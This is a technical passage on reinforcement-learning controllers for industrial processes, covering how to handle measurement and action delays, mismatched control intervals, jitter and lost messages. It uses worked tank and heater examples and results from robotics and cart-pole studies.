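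The measurement must also describe the whole state, and a single temperature rarely does that for a reactor. *Markov decision processes with noise-corrupted and delayed state observations* (1999) covers noisy or incomplete observations. In that case, the policy needs the probability distribution of the state at time t−d and all the actions taken since. A designer can approximate that distribution with several past measurements, so the policy's input in practice often contains both past measurements and past actions.

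### Late measurements and late actions

With an observation delay, the policy receives an old state but its action takes effect at once, whereas with an action delay, the measurement is current but the action takes effect late. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht showed that the two are equivalent when the delays are constant, and that their lengths add.

To see why, suppose the tank's valve responds immediately but the level reading is one step old. The policy with memory becomes u(k) = −(x(k−1) + u(k−1)). If a disturbance raises the level by 1 cm at step 0, the reading shows it at step 1, the policy corrects it, and the error is gone at step 2. This is the same sequence as in the last column of the table. *Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) also includes the network's computing time in the total delay. An engineer who has measured only the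 total delay around a loop therefore doesn't need to find out how much of it arises on each side of the controller.

If computing an action takes longer than a control interval, the policy must start choosing the next action before it has finished choosing the previous one, so the list is missing that action. Chen and colleagues and Liotet both avoid this by making the interval longer than the calculation. Liotet also notes that if the reward for the present state arrives immediately while the measurement is late, the reward reveals something about the hidden state. A simulator can easily supply such a reward, but a designer shouldn't use it as an input to a policy that won't have it on the plant.

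### The price of a longer input

Every step of delay adds one more set of actions to the policy's input. In Morgan's temperature loop, the process and the signal path outside the DCS together had about 23 seconds of delay, not counting the time the controller holds each action. A policy that acts every 10 seconds would need its last three actions, and one that acts every second would need its last 24.

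The number of possible augmented states grows exponentially with the number of past actions they include. If the valve had only ten positions, three past actions would multiply the number of states by 1,000, and 24 would multiply it by 10^24. A neural network doesn't have to visit them all, but it has more to learn from the same data. Chen and colleagues add that, with several steps of delay, standard algorithms need several rounds of updates before an action's effect reaches their estimate of its value. Those algorithms also use data to learn how the list of past actions shifts, although this is known beforehand. The size of the input depends on the delay, so the policy has to be retrained from scratch when the delay changes.

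Wang and colleagues measured these effects on four simulated walking robots. They used an actor-critic algorithm, which trains two networks: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates the future reward of each action. The critic is needed only to train the actor, so in a simulator it can receive the true, undelayed state. The table gives average scores with a constant delay, scaled so that the standard algorithm without delay scores 100. The standard errors are often around 10 points.

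| Actor's input and network | Critic's input | No delay | 1 step | 4 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed state | Delayed state | 100 | 40 | 5 | −1 |
| Augmented state | Augmented state | 106 | 75 | 51 | 27 |
| Delayed state | True state | 99 | 93 | 74 | 32 |
| Augmented state | True state | 101 | 93 | 78 | 65 |
| Augmented state, recurrent network | True state | 84 | 71 | 38 | 21 |
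| Augmented state, transformer | True state | 76 | 72 | 57 | 16 |

In theory, the augmented state is enough for both the actor and the critic, but the policy trained that way lost half its score at a delay of four steps. At that delay, an actor with no memory did better if its critic received the true, undelayed state. At 12 steps, good results required both the augmented state for the actor and the true state for the critic. These results are for walking robots, which fall over when they react late, so the losses may be much smaller on a slow, stable process. The advantage of an undelayed critic should still be available in any process simulator.

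Past actions help a policy handle delay only if it needs them during training. In *Cloud-Edge Training Architecture for Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the policy received its previous five actions to prepare it for delays in the real system, but it learned to ignore them because the simulator had no delay. The researchers then added one step of delay to the simulator so that the policy would need the past actions.

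### Recurrent memory

A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next and updates it with each new measurement and action. It can learn what to retain, so the designer doesn't have to fix how much history to keep. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) notes that recurrent networks are harder to train, because the algorithm must store and process whole sequences and link rewards to events many steps earlier.

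Experiments disagree on whether a recurrent policy outperforms a feedforward one given an explicit list of past inputs. In Wang and colleagues' results, the recurrent actor scored below the feedforward actor with the list at every delay. Delay explains only part of that gap, since the recurrent actor was already 16 points behind without any. But it also lost more as the delay grew, falling from 84 to 21 while the feedforward actor fell from 101 to 65. *Beyond Binary* (2026) reports the opposite ranking in two robot manipulation tasks. Its recurrent policy learned faster and ended up better than feedforward policies that received the last 3, 5, 10 or 20 observations, and the benefit of longer histories levelled off. That comparison did not vary the delay. When the delay is constant and known, theory determines exactly which actions belong in the list, so the explicit list is the safer starting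 point.

An example from process control combines the two. Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Process Control via Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent policy on a simulated process that amounts to

y(t+1) = 0.86 · y(t) + 0.05 · u(t−2)

where y is the measured output. When the policy chooses u(t), the two previous actions have not yet affected the output. The state that Lawrence and colleagues define contains exactly these two actions, besides recent outputs and setpoint errors. The controller followed randomly generated setpoints, but they did not compare it with a policy without memory, so the example can't show how much the memory contributed.

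A recurrent network can also serve as a preprocessor. *DEER* (Xia, Kong and colleagues, 2024) trains one to compress the last received state and an action list of any length into a fixed-size vector, so the policy network can keep the same number of inputs when the delay changes.

### Delays that are a fraction of the control interval

Real delays are seldom whole multiples of the control interval. Chehadeh, Boiko and Zweiri (2022), in *The Role of Time Delay in Sim2real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning*, studied such fractional delays in a simulated drone and concluded that extending the state can compensate for a delay in the action but not for one in the measurement.

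Take a linear process with a control interval h and a delay τ shorter than h. Let Φ(t) describe how the state evolves by itself over a time t, and Γ(t) the effect of a constant action over that time. With an action delay, the previous action stays in force for the first τ seconds of each interval and the new one acts for the rest:

x(k+1) = Φ(h) · x(k) + Φ(h−τ) · Γ(τ) · u(k−1) + Γ(h−τ) · u(k)

When the controller can measure the present state, that state and the previous action are enough to describe the system, and Chehadeh and colleagues agree that this is an ordinary Markov decision problem. With an output delay, the measurement y(k) is the state as it was τ seconds before step k, so the present state x(k) is unmeasured. They argue that describing the system would then take y(k), the previous action and the next measurement y(k+1), which has not arrived yet. They call this "non causal"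 and conclude that the problem is not Markovian without a model-based estimate of the state.

The argument doesn't hold for the system they describe. During the τ seconds since the measurement, the process has been responding to the previous action, which the policy has on record. The present state is therefore

x(k) = Φ(τ) · y(k) + Γ(τ) · u(k−1)

and the next measurement follows from it:

y(k+1) = Φ(h) · y(k) + Φ(h−τ) · Γ(τ) · u(k−1) + Γ(h−τ) · u(k)

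This is the action-delay equation with y in place of x. The equation predicts the next measurement, so the policy doesn't need it as an input. For the tank, suppose the reading is 0.4 of an interval old and shows an error of 1 cm, and the previous order was −1 cm. Since the reading, 40% of that order has taken effect, so the error is now 0.6 cm and the right order is −0.6 cm.

Liotet proves that for any constant delay, in the action or the observation, adding the last d actions to the controller's input is enough, where d is the delay in control intervals, rounded up. A delay of 2.3 intervals requires the last three actions. The controller also needs an estimator or a longer history if the measurement leaves out part of the state, but the drone policy needed neither because it received altitude, velocity and acceleration.

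The drone experiment itself supports the simpler conclusion. Chehadeh and colleagues trained four policies to climb to a set altitude, with a reward that penalised altitude error and vertical speed but not actuator movement. They trained one without delay at a control interval of 5 milliseconds. When they added a 50-millisecond delay, that policy drove the actuator back and forth between its limits, much like the tank policy that only opens or closes a valve fully. A policy trained with the delay but given only the measurement produced smaller and slower oscillations. Adding the previous action to its input made the oscillations much smaller still, and the drone climbed about as fast as before.

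Policies with that extra input behaved almost identically whether the delay was in the output or in the action. Chehadeh and colleagues suggest that the network may have memorised the dynamics, since training and testing used the same model. A simpler explanation is that the two problems are mathematically the same.

The first policy acted every 5 milliseconds and the three trained with delay acted every 60, so the differences between the first policy and the others may not come only from training with delay. The evidence for the effect of the previous action is more convincing because it comes from policies that acted at the same interval. All the results come from one simulated drone.

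Chehadeh and colleagues chose the 60-millisecond interval to exceed the delay, so that the policy would need only one past action. On a slow process, the same choice adds much more delay. Morgan's loop would need an interval of more than 23 seconds, which would raise the average delay from holding each action from 5 seconds to about 12.

### From information lag to the 2026 survey

Operations researchers worked on this problem long before deep learning. Liotet traces the augmented-state approach to 1972. *Markov Decision Processes with State-Information Lag*, published that year, shows that a process whose state becomes known one step late can still be treated as a Markov decision process. *State information lag markov decision process with control limit rule* (Kim, 1985) uses the reward lost through the lag to measure the value of a faster information system. A plant could use the same calculation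 to decide whether to buy a faster analyser. According to Liotet, publications from 1987 and 1992 established that processes with action or observation delays of any constant length can also be reduced to Markov decision processes, and Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht later treated the two kinds of delay together. *Networked Markov Decision Processes With Delays* (Adlakha, Lall and Goldsmith) extends the idea to linked subsystems whose signals arrive late at other subsystems and at a central controller, and gives an explicit bound on how much history the best control requires.

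Later work with neural networks uses the same state representation. For an action delay, *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) uses the current state and the pending actions. For an observation delay, *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) uses the last observed state and the actions taken since then.

Alves Neto's survey gives a different formula for an observation delay of d steps. In the notation used here, it is

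(x_t, x_(t−1), …, x_(t−d), u_(t−1), …, u_(t−d))

An augmented state that includes x_t or any other state newer than x_(t−d) can't be the input of a delayed policy. The survey itself defines the observation at time t as x_(t−d), so the newer states have not arrived yet. Removing them leaves the correct augmented state.

The slip could cause trouble because a simulator has x_t in memory, so a program that follows the formula would run without an error. The critic may use x_t during training, but the actor must not. On the tank, an actor with access to x_t would learn u = −x and ignore the rest of its input. On the plant, that input would hold the newest reading, which is one step old, and the level would oscillate with a period of six steps.

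## Running a controller at a different interval from the one it was trained at

A neural network gives the same output for the same inputs whether the DCS calls it every second or every minute. But during training, each action lasted one control interval, and the size of action that earned the most reward depended on that duration, so the weights implicitly reflect the training interval. A PID block avoids this problem because its formula includes the scan interval, which the DCS updates when an engineer changes the setting.

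The interval can change unintentionally. A simulator may use a 10-second step while the control module runs every second, or a data server may deliver values less often than the programmer requested. The effects depend on whether the interval becomes longer or shorter and on what the policy's output represents.

### Flow policies and slow execution

Take the tank again, this time with no dead time. Let x be the level error in centimetres and u the rate at which the policy makes the level change, in centimetres per second. A policy trained at interval T to remove the error as fast as possible learns

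u = −x/T

because a flow of that size, held for T seconds, changes the level by exactly −x. If the same policy runs at interval T', the flow lasts T' seconds instead, and the error after one step is

x(k+1) = x(k) − T' · x(k)/T = (1 − T'/T) · x(k)

At T' = 2T the factor is −1. Each correction is twice as large as it should be, so the level oscillates forever at its original amplitude. The oscillation grows beyond 2T. The half-interval rule would put the limit at 3.1T, which is much too high here. The table gives the results for a policy trained at 10 seconds.

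| Execution interval (s) | Factor per step | Error after 60 s, from 1 cm (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 0.06 |
| 20 | −1 | −1 |
| 30 | −2 | 4 |

A gentler policy can run at a longer interval. If it removes only a quarter of the error per training step, the limit rises from 2T to 8T.

Running this policy at a shorter interval than it was trained at does little harm. At a tenth of the training interval T, the level returns smoothly but more slowly, with 35% of the error remaining after T seconds instead of none. The loop also tolerates more dead time, because each action uses a more recent measurement. If T is 10 seconds, the policy is stable at its training interval for dead times below 10 seconds, but when run every second it is stable for dead times up to about 15 seconds.

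### Incremental policies and fast execution

An incremental action moves the valve relative to its current position, and the change lasts until a later action reverses it. Designers like this form because it limits how far one bad decision can move the valve. It also makes the policy an integrator that adds a change at each decision, so how fast it integrates depends on the control interval.

Consider a process so fast that its output follows the valve completely within one control interval, apart from a dead time θ. A short flow loop comes close. The output is K times the valve position θ seconds earlier, and e is its deviation from the setpoint. Suppose the policy has learned to correct a fraction a of the error at every decision:

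Δv = −a · e/K

If the dead time is shorter than one interval, the next reading already includes the correction, and the error shrinks by the factor 1 − a. If m whole intervals fit into the dead time, the policy sees each correction m steps late:

e(k+1) = e(k) − a · e(k−m)

This is the delayed tank equation from before, and its stability limit is

a < 2 · sin(π / (4m + 2))

which gives 2, 1, 0.618 and 0.445 for m = 0, 1, 2 and 3. A policy with a = 0.5 is stable as long as no more than two whole intervals fit into the dead time. At a 10-second interval, it tolerates any dead time below 30 seconds. At a 1-second interval, the limit is 3 seconds. The equation contains the dead time only as a number of steps, so running the policy ten times as often cuts the tolerable dead time exactly tenfold.

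With a dead time of 5 seconds, this policy would halve the error every 10 seconds at its training interval. If it were called every second, it would send five more corrections before the first one showed in the measurement. The loop would then oscillate with growing amplitude until the valve reached its limits.

The calculation neglects the process lag, the valve's travel time and any signal filter, which usually make the problem worse. Faster integration raises the loop's crossover frequency, and each lag adds more phase lag at the higher frequency. If the process has a time constant of 5 seconds and the loop is treated as continuous, the total delay it tolerates falls by a factor of about 13, from about 27 seconds to 2.1.

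An incremental policy becomes sluggish when it runs less often than it did in training. With a = 0.5, it needs four decisions to reduce the error to 6% of its initial value, which takes 40 seconds at the 10-second training interval but four minutes if the policy runs once a minute. The loop stays stable on this fast process, but it takes six times as long to correct a disturbance.

Multiplying every increment by T'/T looks like an obvious repair, and for this simple policy it works. It can fail for a policy that has learned something closer to PI control. In incremental form, a PI controller computes

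Δv = −K_c · [(e(k) − e(k−1)) + (T/τ_I) · e(k)]

Only the second term needs to be scaled with the interval. The first already shrinks because the error changes less between closer samples. If a network implemented the heater's PI controller, multiplying its whole output by one-tenth would restore the correct integral action but cut the proportional gain from 1.24 to 0.124. In a continuous approximation, the loop would still be stable, but its phase margin would fall from 61 to 27 degrees, below the usual 30-degree minimum.

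### Inputs that change meaning

A policy can go wrong even when its output needs no correction, because many common inputs also contain the interval.

A designer often supplies the last two readings and leaves the network to work out how fast the variable is changing. If a temperature rises by 0.1 °C per second, readings 10 seconds apart differ by 1 °C, while readings 1 second apart differ by 0.1 °C. A network trained at 10-second intervals but run at 1-second intervals therefore responds as if the temperature were rising a tenth as fast, and starts slowing the rise too late. Sensor noise doesn't shrink with the interval. If each reading has independent noise of 0.05 °C, the difference between two readings has noise of 0.07 °C at either interval, which is small compared with 1 °C but hard to separate from 0.1 °C. Dividing the difference by the elapsed time gives the correct slope, but the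 slope is ten times noisier at 1 second than at 10, so it usually needs a filter, which adds lag.

If the program accumulates error by adding the current error at each call, the total grows ten times as fast when the policy runs ten times as often. For the heater's PI controller, this would be the same as cutting the integral time from 55 to 5.5 seconds. In a continuous approximation, the loop remains stable up to roughly a fivefold increase in call rate, but at tenfold its gain is about three times the stability limit. The program can prevent this by multiplying each error by the seconds since the last call before adding it.

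A stacked history covers less time when its entries are closer together. In Morgan's loop, the three past actions that a policy needs at a 10-second interval cover only 3 seconds if the policy runs every second, leaving out the other 20 seconds of pending corrections. The policy then repeats corrections it has already sent, like the tank policy without memory. Keeping the entries 10 seconds apart restores the time span, but three entries can't hold all thirty actions. Averages over each 10-second block are a reasonable substitute if the valve moves slowly.

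A recurrent network's memory also fades with each update. If a hidden value decays by 10% per update, it halves in 66 seconds at a training interval of 10 seconds, but in 6.6 seconds at an interval of 1 second. A designer can't easily correct this from outside the network, because the decay is part of its weights.

### Robot arms at the wrong rate

The largest direct test comes from robotics. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They changed the simulated robot, including its control rate, but kept its tasks the same. The models had trained at 20 decisions per second (20 Hz), and the researchers ran them at 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 Hz. Each model attempted 500 episodes at each rate in each of the four task groups it covered. The time allowed for a task stayed the same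 in seconds. The researchers had predicted a mild effect.

At a quarter of the trained rate, the average success rate of the eight models tested on all four groups fell from 93% to 15%. The table gives the success rates of three of these models, averaged over the four groups.

| Control rate | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | 47% | 9% | 4% |
| 10 Hz | 91% | 75% | 40% |
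| 20 Hz (trained) | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 25 Hz | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| 50 Hz | 95% | 83% | 56% |
| 100 Hz | 93% | 67% | 14% |

These models overshot when run slowly, although most of them output incremental actions and so, by the argument above, should only have become sluggish. The arm applies each commanded displacement from its measured position at that moment, and at 20 Hz it completes only about 17% of the displacement before the next command replaces it. The policies had therefore learned to request much larger movements than they needed, and they overshot at 5 Hz because the arm completes about 64% of each one. When Cui and colleagues replayed one sequence of eight actions at both rates, the arm travelled 4.8 cm at 20 Hz and 17.4 cm at 5 Hz. This was a single sequence, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how large the effect typically is.

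When an increment is added to the measured position and the machine never completes it, the increment acts like a speed, so the arm failed in the same direction as the tank's flow policy. For a policy that writes temperature setpoints, the effect also depends on what the increment is added to. If the policy adds it to the measured temperature, the increment behaves roughly like a rate, provided the lower-level control loop is slow. If the policy adds it to the previous setpoint, the increments accumulate, and the danger is running the policy at a shorter interval than it was trained at.

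The second cause was the time between new sets of images. These models plan several actions from one set of images and carry them out without new images. OpenVLA-OFT executes eight actions per plan, which takes 0.4 seconds at 20 Hz and 1.6 seconds at 5 Hz. Cui and colleagues tried two corrections to separate the causes. One allowed the original number of decisions, which gives the arm four times as long at 5 Hz. The other kept the original time limit but gave the model new images after the same number of seconds as in normal operation. The table gives success at 5 Hz as a share of each model's normal success.

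| Correction at 5 Hz | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| Four times as long | 21% | 80% |
| New images at the original time spacing | 80% | 89% |

Giving OpenVLA-OFT new images more often recovered most of its lost performance. Each command still moved the arm too far, but the model could correct the overshoot before it built up. The π0.5 model normally takes a new image after five actions, so it had less to gain, and at 10 Hz extra time helped it slightly more than extra images did. At high rates, frequent images were essential. When Cui and colleagues made it carry out all ten planned actions before taking a new image at 100 Hz, its success relative to normal dropped from 93% to 49%.

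Absolute actions did not protect against every change. X-VLA, which outputs target positions instead of displacements, was almost unaffected by a miscalibrated arm but averaged only 56% over the five altered rates. The length of its plans may explain this result better than the type of action, because it carries out 30 actions per plan, which takes 6 seconds without new images at 5 Hz. The models also differ in training data, and the benchmark can't separate these causes.

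A pilot version of the benchmark also delayed the commands, and a delay of 400 milliseconds cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. Cui and colleagues left latency out of the final scores because software around the policy could remove the fault by waiting for the arm to settle and then planning again. That is possible when the objects on the table stay where they are, but a reactor with a changing feed would keep changing during the wait.

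### Balancing a pole at a finer interval

Three studies used the cart-pole, a simulated cart that must keep a hinged pole upright. Their policies compute a force directly from measured positions and speeds, without running totals, histories or incremental outputs. The simulations also have no dead time.

Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues (2020) reported the earliest of these results in *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. They learned policies for balancing a pole from data recorded every 5 milliseconds, assuming during learning that each action would last for 1, 2, 4 or more of those steps. They then ran every policy at every interval. The figures are average returns over 20 runs, and a policy that never let the pole fall would earn about 288.

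| Interval assumed in training | Run at 5 ms | Run at 10 ms | Run at 20 ms | Run at 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 172 | 174 | 113 | 10 |
| 10 ms | 178 | 182 | 152 | 10 |
| 20 ms | 276 | 287 | 237 | 10 |
| 40 ms | 284 | 281 | 212 | 10 |
| 1,280 ms | 283 | 283 | 224 | 10 |

In cart-pole tests by Metelli and colleagues, every policy failed when run at 40 milliseconds, including the one trained for that interval. But the policies trained for long intervals did far better than those trained for short ones when run at 5 or 10 milliseconds. The effects of actions were easier to learn with a long training interval, and the pole was easier to balance when the controller acted more often. Metelli and colleagues presented this as a preliminary finding and asked whether it was specific to the cart-pole.

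Two studies from 2026 tested the same idea with methods built for it. Both use PhiBE, an equation that estimates a system's continuous motion from measurements taken at intervals. In *PhiBE-Q-Learning*, Zhu (2026) trained one policy with standard Q-learning and another with the PhiBE method, both on the same 2,000 recorded transitions, in which each force lasted up to 0.2 seconds. Zhu then ran each policy for 100 episodes of up to 10 seconds.

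| Execution interval | Q-learning, mean survival | PhiBE, mean survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s (trained) | 1.28 s | 0.88 s |
| 0.02 s | 1.27 s | 10 s |
| 0.002 s | 1.29 s | 10 s |

The 0.2-second interval was too long because the policy could apply only a force of 50 units in either direction or no force at all. By the simulation's equations, one such push held for 0.2 seconds turns an upright pole by about 11 degrees and leaves it rotating at about 2 radians per second. With shorter pushes, the PhiBE policy kept the pole up in every episode. The Q-learning policy failed at every interval, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of interval mismatch.

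*A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger comparison. At the training interval of 0.1215 seconds, policies trained with the standard method survived for 5.37 seconds and PhiBE policies for 1.23. When the policies ran 100 times as often, the PhiBE policies lasted longer, at 8.87 seconds against 3.19. These are averages over 30 training runs, with episodes capped at 12.15 seconds.

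The standard policy thus became worse when it could react faster. One plausible reason is that it learned to leave small tilts alone during training, when pushes were long and a full push would overshoot. It would then still wait at shorter intervals, when a brief push could correct the tilt. The PhiBE policy survived longest at ten times the training rate, but 52% of its episodes still ended in failure at that rate, and 62% did at 100 times the training rate.

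### What carries over to slow processes

Control intervals for a pole and a heater should be compared relative to each process's time scale. In Zhu's simulation, a small uncorrected tilt of the pole grows by a factor of e in about 0.24 seconds, so the 0.2-second training interval was nearly as long as that time scale. A similarly coarse interval for the heater would be tens of seconds. Changing the heater's interval from 2 seconds to 1 should therefore matter far less, provided the inputs and outputs don't depend on the interval. Metelli and colleagues note that faster control may bring negligible gains when a system evolves slowly.

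In a pole-balancing test, the episode ends when the pole tilts too far, whereas most heaters and flow loops settle by themselves, and poor timing makes them oscillate or recover slowly. A success rate from a robot test can't predict how large that oscillation would be.

The cart-pole results and the tank calculation both show that a policy that maps the measured state directly to a force or a flow usually tolerates faster execution much better than slower execution. It would be risky to assume the same of process control in general, because process policies often use incremental actions and accumulated errors, and their loops contain dead time. These features make fast execution dangerous, and none of the three cart-pole tests included any of them. An engineer moving a policy with these features from a 10-second simulator to a 1-second control module should expect trouble, even though the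 robots mostly did well at 25 Hz.

The simplest precaution is to run the controller at its training interval. If a policy was trained at a ten-second interval, a DCS that scans every second can call it at every tenth scan and hold its output in between. The hold delay then stays the same as in training.

### Choosing the training interval

A shorter interval lets a controller respond sooner to disturbances. Any schedule of actions that is possible with a 10-second interval is also possible with a 1-second interval, so in principle the best policy at the shorter interval can't be worse, but it may be harder to learn.

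Q-learning estimates the value Q(x, u) of taking action u in state x for one interval and following a given policy afterwards, then ranks actions by this value. As the interval shrinks, each action has less time to affect the outcome, so the values of all actions approach each other. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) analysed this problem for deep networks in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, building on an argument from the 1990s.

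The tank example shows how quickly the difference disappears. Suppose the level is 1 cm too high and the penalty is the squared error, added up over time. For one interval, the policy can either do nothing or lower the level at 0.1 cm per second. In both cases, a proportional controller then reduces the remaining error at a rate of 10% per second.

| Interval (s) | Cost of doing nothing first | Cost of draining first | Difference |
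|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.0 | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.95 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

A network that estimates these costs with a typical error of 0.5 would almost always choose correctly at the 10-second interval. At 0.1 seconds, its error is five times the difference between the actions' costs, so its choice is close to a guess. The policy fails even though the estimated costs look accurate, because nearly all of each cost comes from the state rather than the action.

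Tallec and colleagues' remedy splits the value into two parts:

Q(x, u) = V(x) + T · A(x, u)

V is the value of the state, and A is the advantage of an action per second. In the table, the difference divided by the interval is 1.17, 1.05 and 1.0, so a network that learns A has a signal of almost constant size, but it has to learn V and A together.

Zhu's newer method needs only one function. It defines the action value as the state's value plus the advantage per second divided by the discount rate, so the part that depends on the action no longer shrinks with the interval. To learn this function, the algorithm estimates the state's rate of change by dividing each observed change in the state by the interval. In a test with six basis functions that could not represent the true values exactly, the error of the standard method's policy grew as the interval fell from 1 to 0.01, while the PhiBE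 policy's error stayed nearly constant.

This removes one reason to avoid short intervals, but noise is another. When a process has random disturbances, the change over a very short interval is mostly noise, and dividing by that interval magnifies it. Yao and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated problem whose best achievable value is 2. With 2,000 transitions, their policies fell short of that value by an average of 0.003 at an interval of 0.02 time units and 0.82 at 0.0001. With 10,000 transitions, the best interval they tried was 0.3.

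Their error bound explains the pattern. At short intervals, the sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(nT), where n is the number of transitions and T is the interval, so nT is the total time the data cover. Recording a plant ten times as often for the same number of hours gives ten times as many samples but leaves nT unchanged, so by this bound it does not reduce the sampling error. The bound also assumes that transitions are independent, but successive samples from one plant are not, so the real benefit may be even smaller.

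Dead time creates a further difficulty that these studies don't address. Their algorithms learn an action's effect from the change in the state during the interval that follows it. If a process has 20 seconds of dead time and the policy acts every second, a new action has no effect during the next second. The method then needs the augmented state as its input, and even then the change in temperature gives information about only the oldest pending action.

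Metelli and colleagues studied this trade-off. On the cart-pole, policies run at the interval assumed in training received rewards of 170 at 5 milliseconds, 240 at 20 milliseconds and 10 at 40 milliseconds. The best interval also depended on the amount of data. In a simulated currency-trading task, holding each position for several minutes worked better when the algorithm had few recorded days to learn from, while deciding every minute worked best when it had many. They also propose a score for choosing the interval from recorded data, without new trials. Choosing by this score gave the best interval every time on the cart-pole, but not always on seven other tasks.

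Comparing intervals also requires adjusting the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and a 10-second interval, rewards count for roughly 100 steps, or 1,000 seconds. Keeping 0.99 at a 1-second interval would shorten that horizon to 100 seconds, and a policy for a slow process might ignore most of an action's effect. The equivalent value for the 1-second interval is 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.999.

One direct comparison across intervals in process control comes from *Deep reinforcement learning for the control of microbial co-cultures in bioreactors* (Treloar, Fedorec and colleagues, 2020), which tested a learned controller and a PI controller at sampling intervals from 5 to 60 minutes. Both used the nutrient feeds to control the populations of two microbial species in a simulated bioreactor. The learned controller did better when measurements were infrequent, even though it could only turn each feed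 fully on or off, while the PI controller could adjust it continuously.

The study retrained the agent for each interval, so it does not show whether an agent trained at 5 minutes could run at 60. The tank calculation suggests it could not, since a twelvefold increase is far beyond the twofold limit of an aggressive flow policy. The result does show that learned control can still work at a long interval if the training includes it. An agent trained to make hourly decisions can account for all the growth that will occur while a feed stays on for the hour, whereas a PI controller reacts only to present and past errors.

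### Policies that account for elapsed time

A designer who expects the interval to change can build time into the policy. One option is to let the network output a rate, such as valve travel in percent per second, and have the surrounding program multiply it by the seconds that each decision covers. For the fast process above, an incremental policy that corrects half of the error every 10 seconds then corrects 5% of it every second. The error changes per step by the factor

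1 − a · T'/T

where the original incremental policy always had 1 − a. Integration now proceeds at the same speed at every interval, and fast execution no longer reduces the tolerable dead time.

A rate output also introduces an upper limit on the interval. With a = 0.5 and T = 10 seconds, the factor reaches −1 at T' = 40 seconds, and the loop becomes unstable beyond that. The original incremental policy would have been slow at that interval but stable. A rate output thus gives an incremental policy the same weakness as a flow policy. It is still worth using if the DCS may run faster than the simulator. If communication may become slower, the program should also cap the elapsed time in the multiplication.

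The other option is to give the interval to the network as an input. On the tank, a policy that receives T' can learn u = −x/T' and remove the error in one step at any interval it was trained on. It can also act more cautiously when the next chance to correct an error is far away, which a fixed rate can't do. The network learns this only if the interval varies during training, because otherwise the extra input is constant and training can't teach the network how to respond to it. Its response to intervals outside the training range is unpredictable.

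The learning algorithm needs the elapsed time too. In Yao and colleagues' cart-pole data, some transitions ended early because the pole fell. They recorded each transition's actual duration τ, discounted the next state's value by e^(−βτ), where β is the discount rate per second, and gave shorter transitions proportionally less weight. The same method would let an algorithm learn from a plant's historical records even if the scan interval had changed over the years.

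Neither option corrects inputs measured in steps. Slopes still have to be per second, accumulated errors have to include the elapsed time, and past actions need either a fixed spacing or a time stamp. The controller can measure the time since its last decision, but the time until the next one determines how long the new action will last. These times are equal when the interval is steady. If the interval varies at random, the action's duration is still unknown when the policy chooses it. If the interval is steady but the whole process is slower or faster than the simulated one, another option is to rescale time to fit the trained agent.

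## Jitter, lost data and measurements that update at different rates

Rescaling time and matching the training interval both rely on steady timing. On a plant network, message delays vary, some messages are lost, and sensors update at different rates. Lund University's *JitterTime* calculates how much such faults degrade a controller's performance. It covers late signals, lost samples, lost control actions, drifting clocks and random sampling. These faults cause a policy to err in different ways, although engineers often call them all jitter.

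| Fault | What the policy receives | What it wrongly assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Varying latency | Readings of different ages, sometimes out of order | All readings are equally old |
| Varying control interval | Current readings at uneven spacing | The next action will last as long as in training |
| Lost messages | The previous reading again | The process has not changed |
| Different refresh rates | A mixture of fresh and held values | All values describe the same moment |

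Suppose a temperature rises steadily by 0.1 °C per second and a policy reads it every 10 seconds. If successive readings are 4, 9 and 4 seconds old, they rise by 0.5 °C and then by 1.5 °C, so the steady rise looks like a sudden acceleration. If two readings arrive in the wrong order, the temperature seems to fall.

A varying control interval can destabilise a loop even when every reading is current. Take a process that oscillates by itself with slowly growing swings,

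x″ = 0.1 · x′ − 2 · x + u

and a controller that sets u to the latest sample of x and holds it. Sampling every 3 seconds makes the oscillation die out, and so does sampling every 1.5 seconds. If the two intervals alternate, the deviation eventually grows by 20% with each pair of samples. Testing each interval separately therefore doesn't establish that a mixture is safe. Hetel, Fiter and colleagues, in *Recent developments on the stability of systems with aperiodic sampling*, review methods for checking arbitrary mixtures. The tank without dead time is immune, because each step multiplies its error by a single number, but dead time or integral action removes that protection.

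When a reading does not arrive, most systems hold the last value. Xia and colleagues model this as a delay that grows by one step with each loss, up to a cap, and returns to its base value when a message gets through. If a network loses 10% of messages at random and the policy runs every second, losses add only 0.11 seconds to the average age of the readings. But a run of three or more losses starts about every 18 minutes. Interference tends to cause losses in bursts, which makes long runs more common.

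Lost commands matter more for incremental policies. If a command to open the valve by 2% is lost, the valve never makes that move, but the policy's list of past actions still includes it. If commands specify the valve's new position instead, the next message corrects the error. The software around an incremental policy can add up the increments and send the resulting position.

### Why the average delay can mislead

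Suppose the network usually adds 5 seconds of delay to the heater loop, but adds 35 seconds for ten minutes every two hours. The average delay is 7.5 seconds, well within the heater's delay margin of 27.8 seconds. During those ten minutes, however, each oscillation is 55% larger than the one before, so a deviation grows about fourfold.

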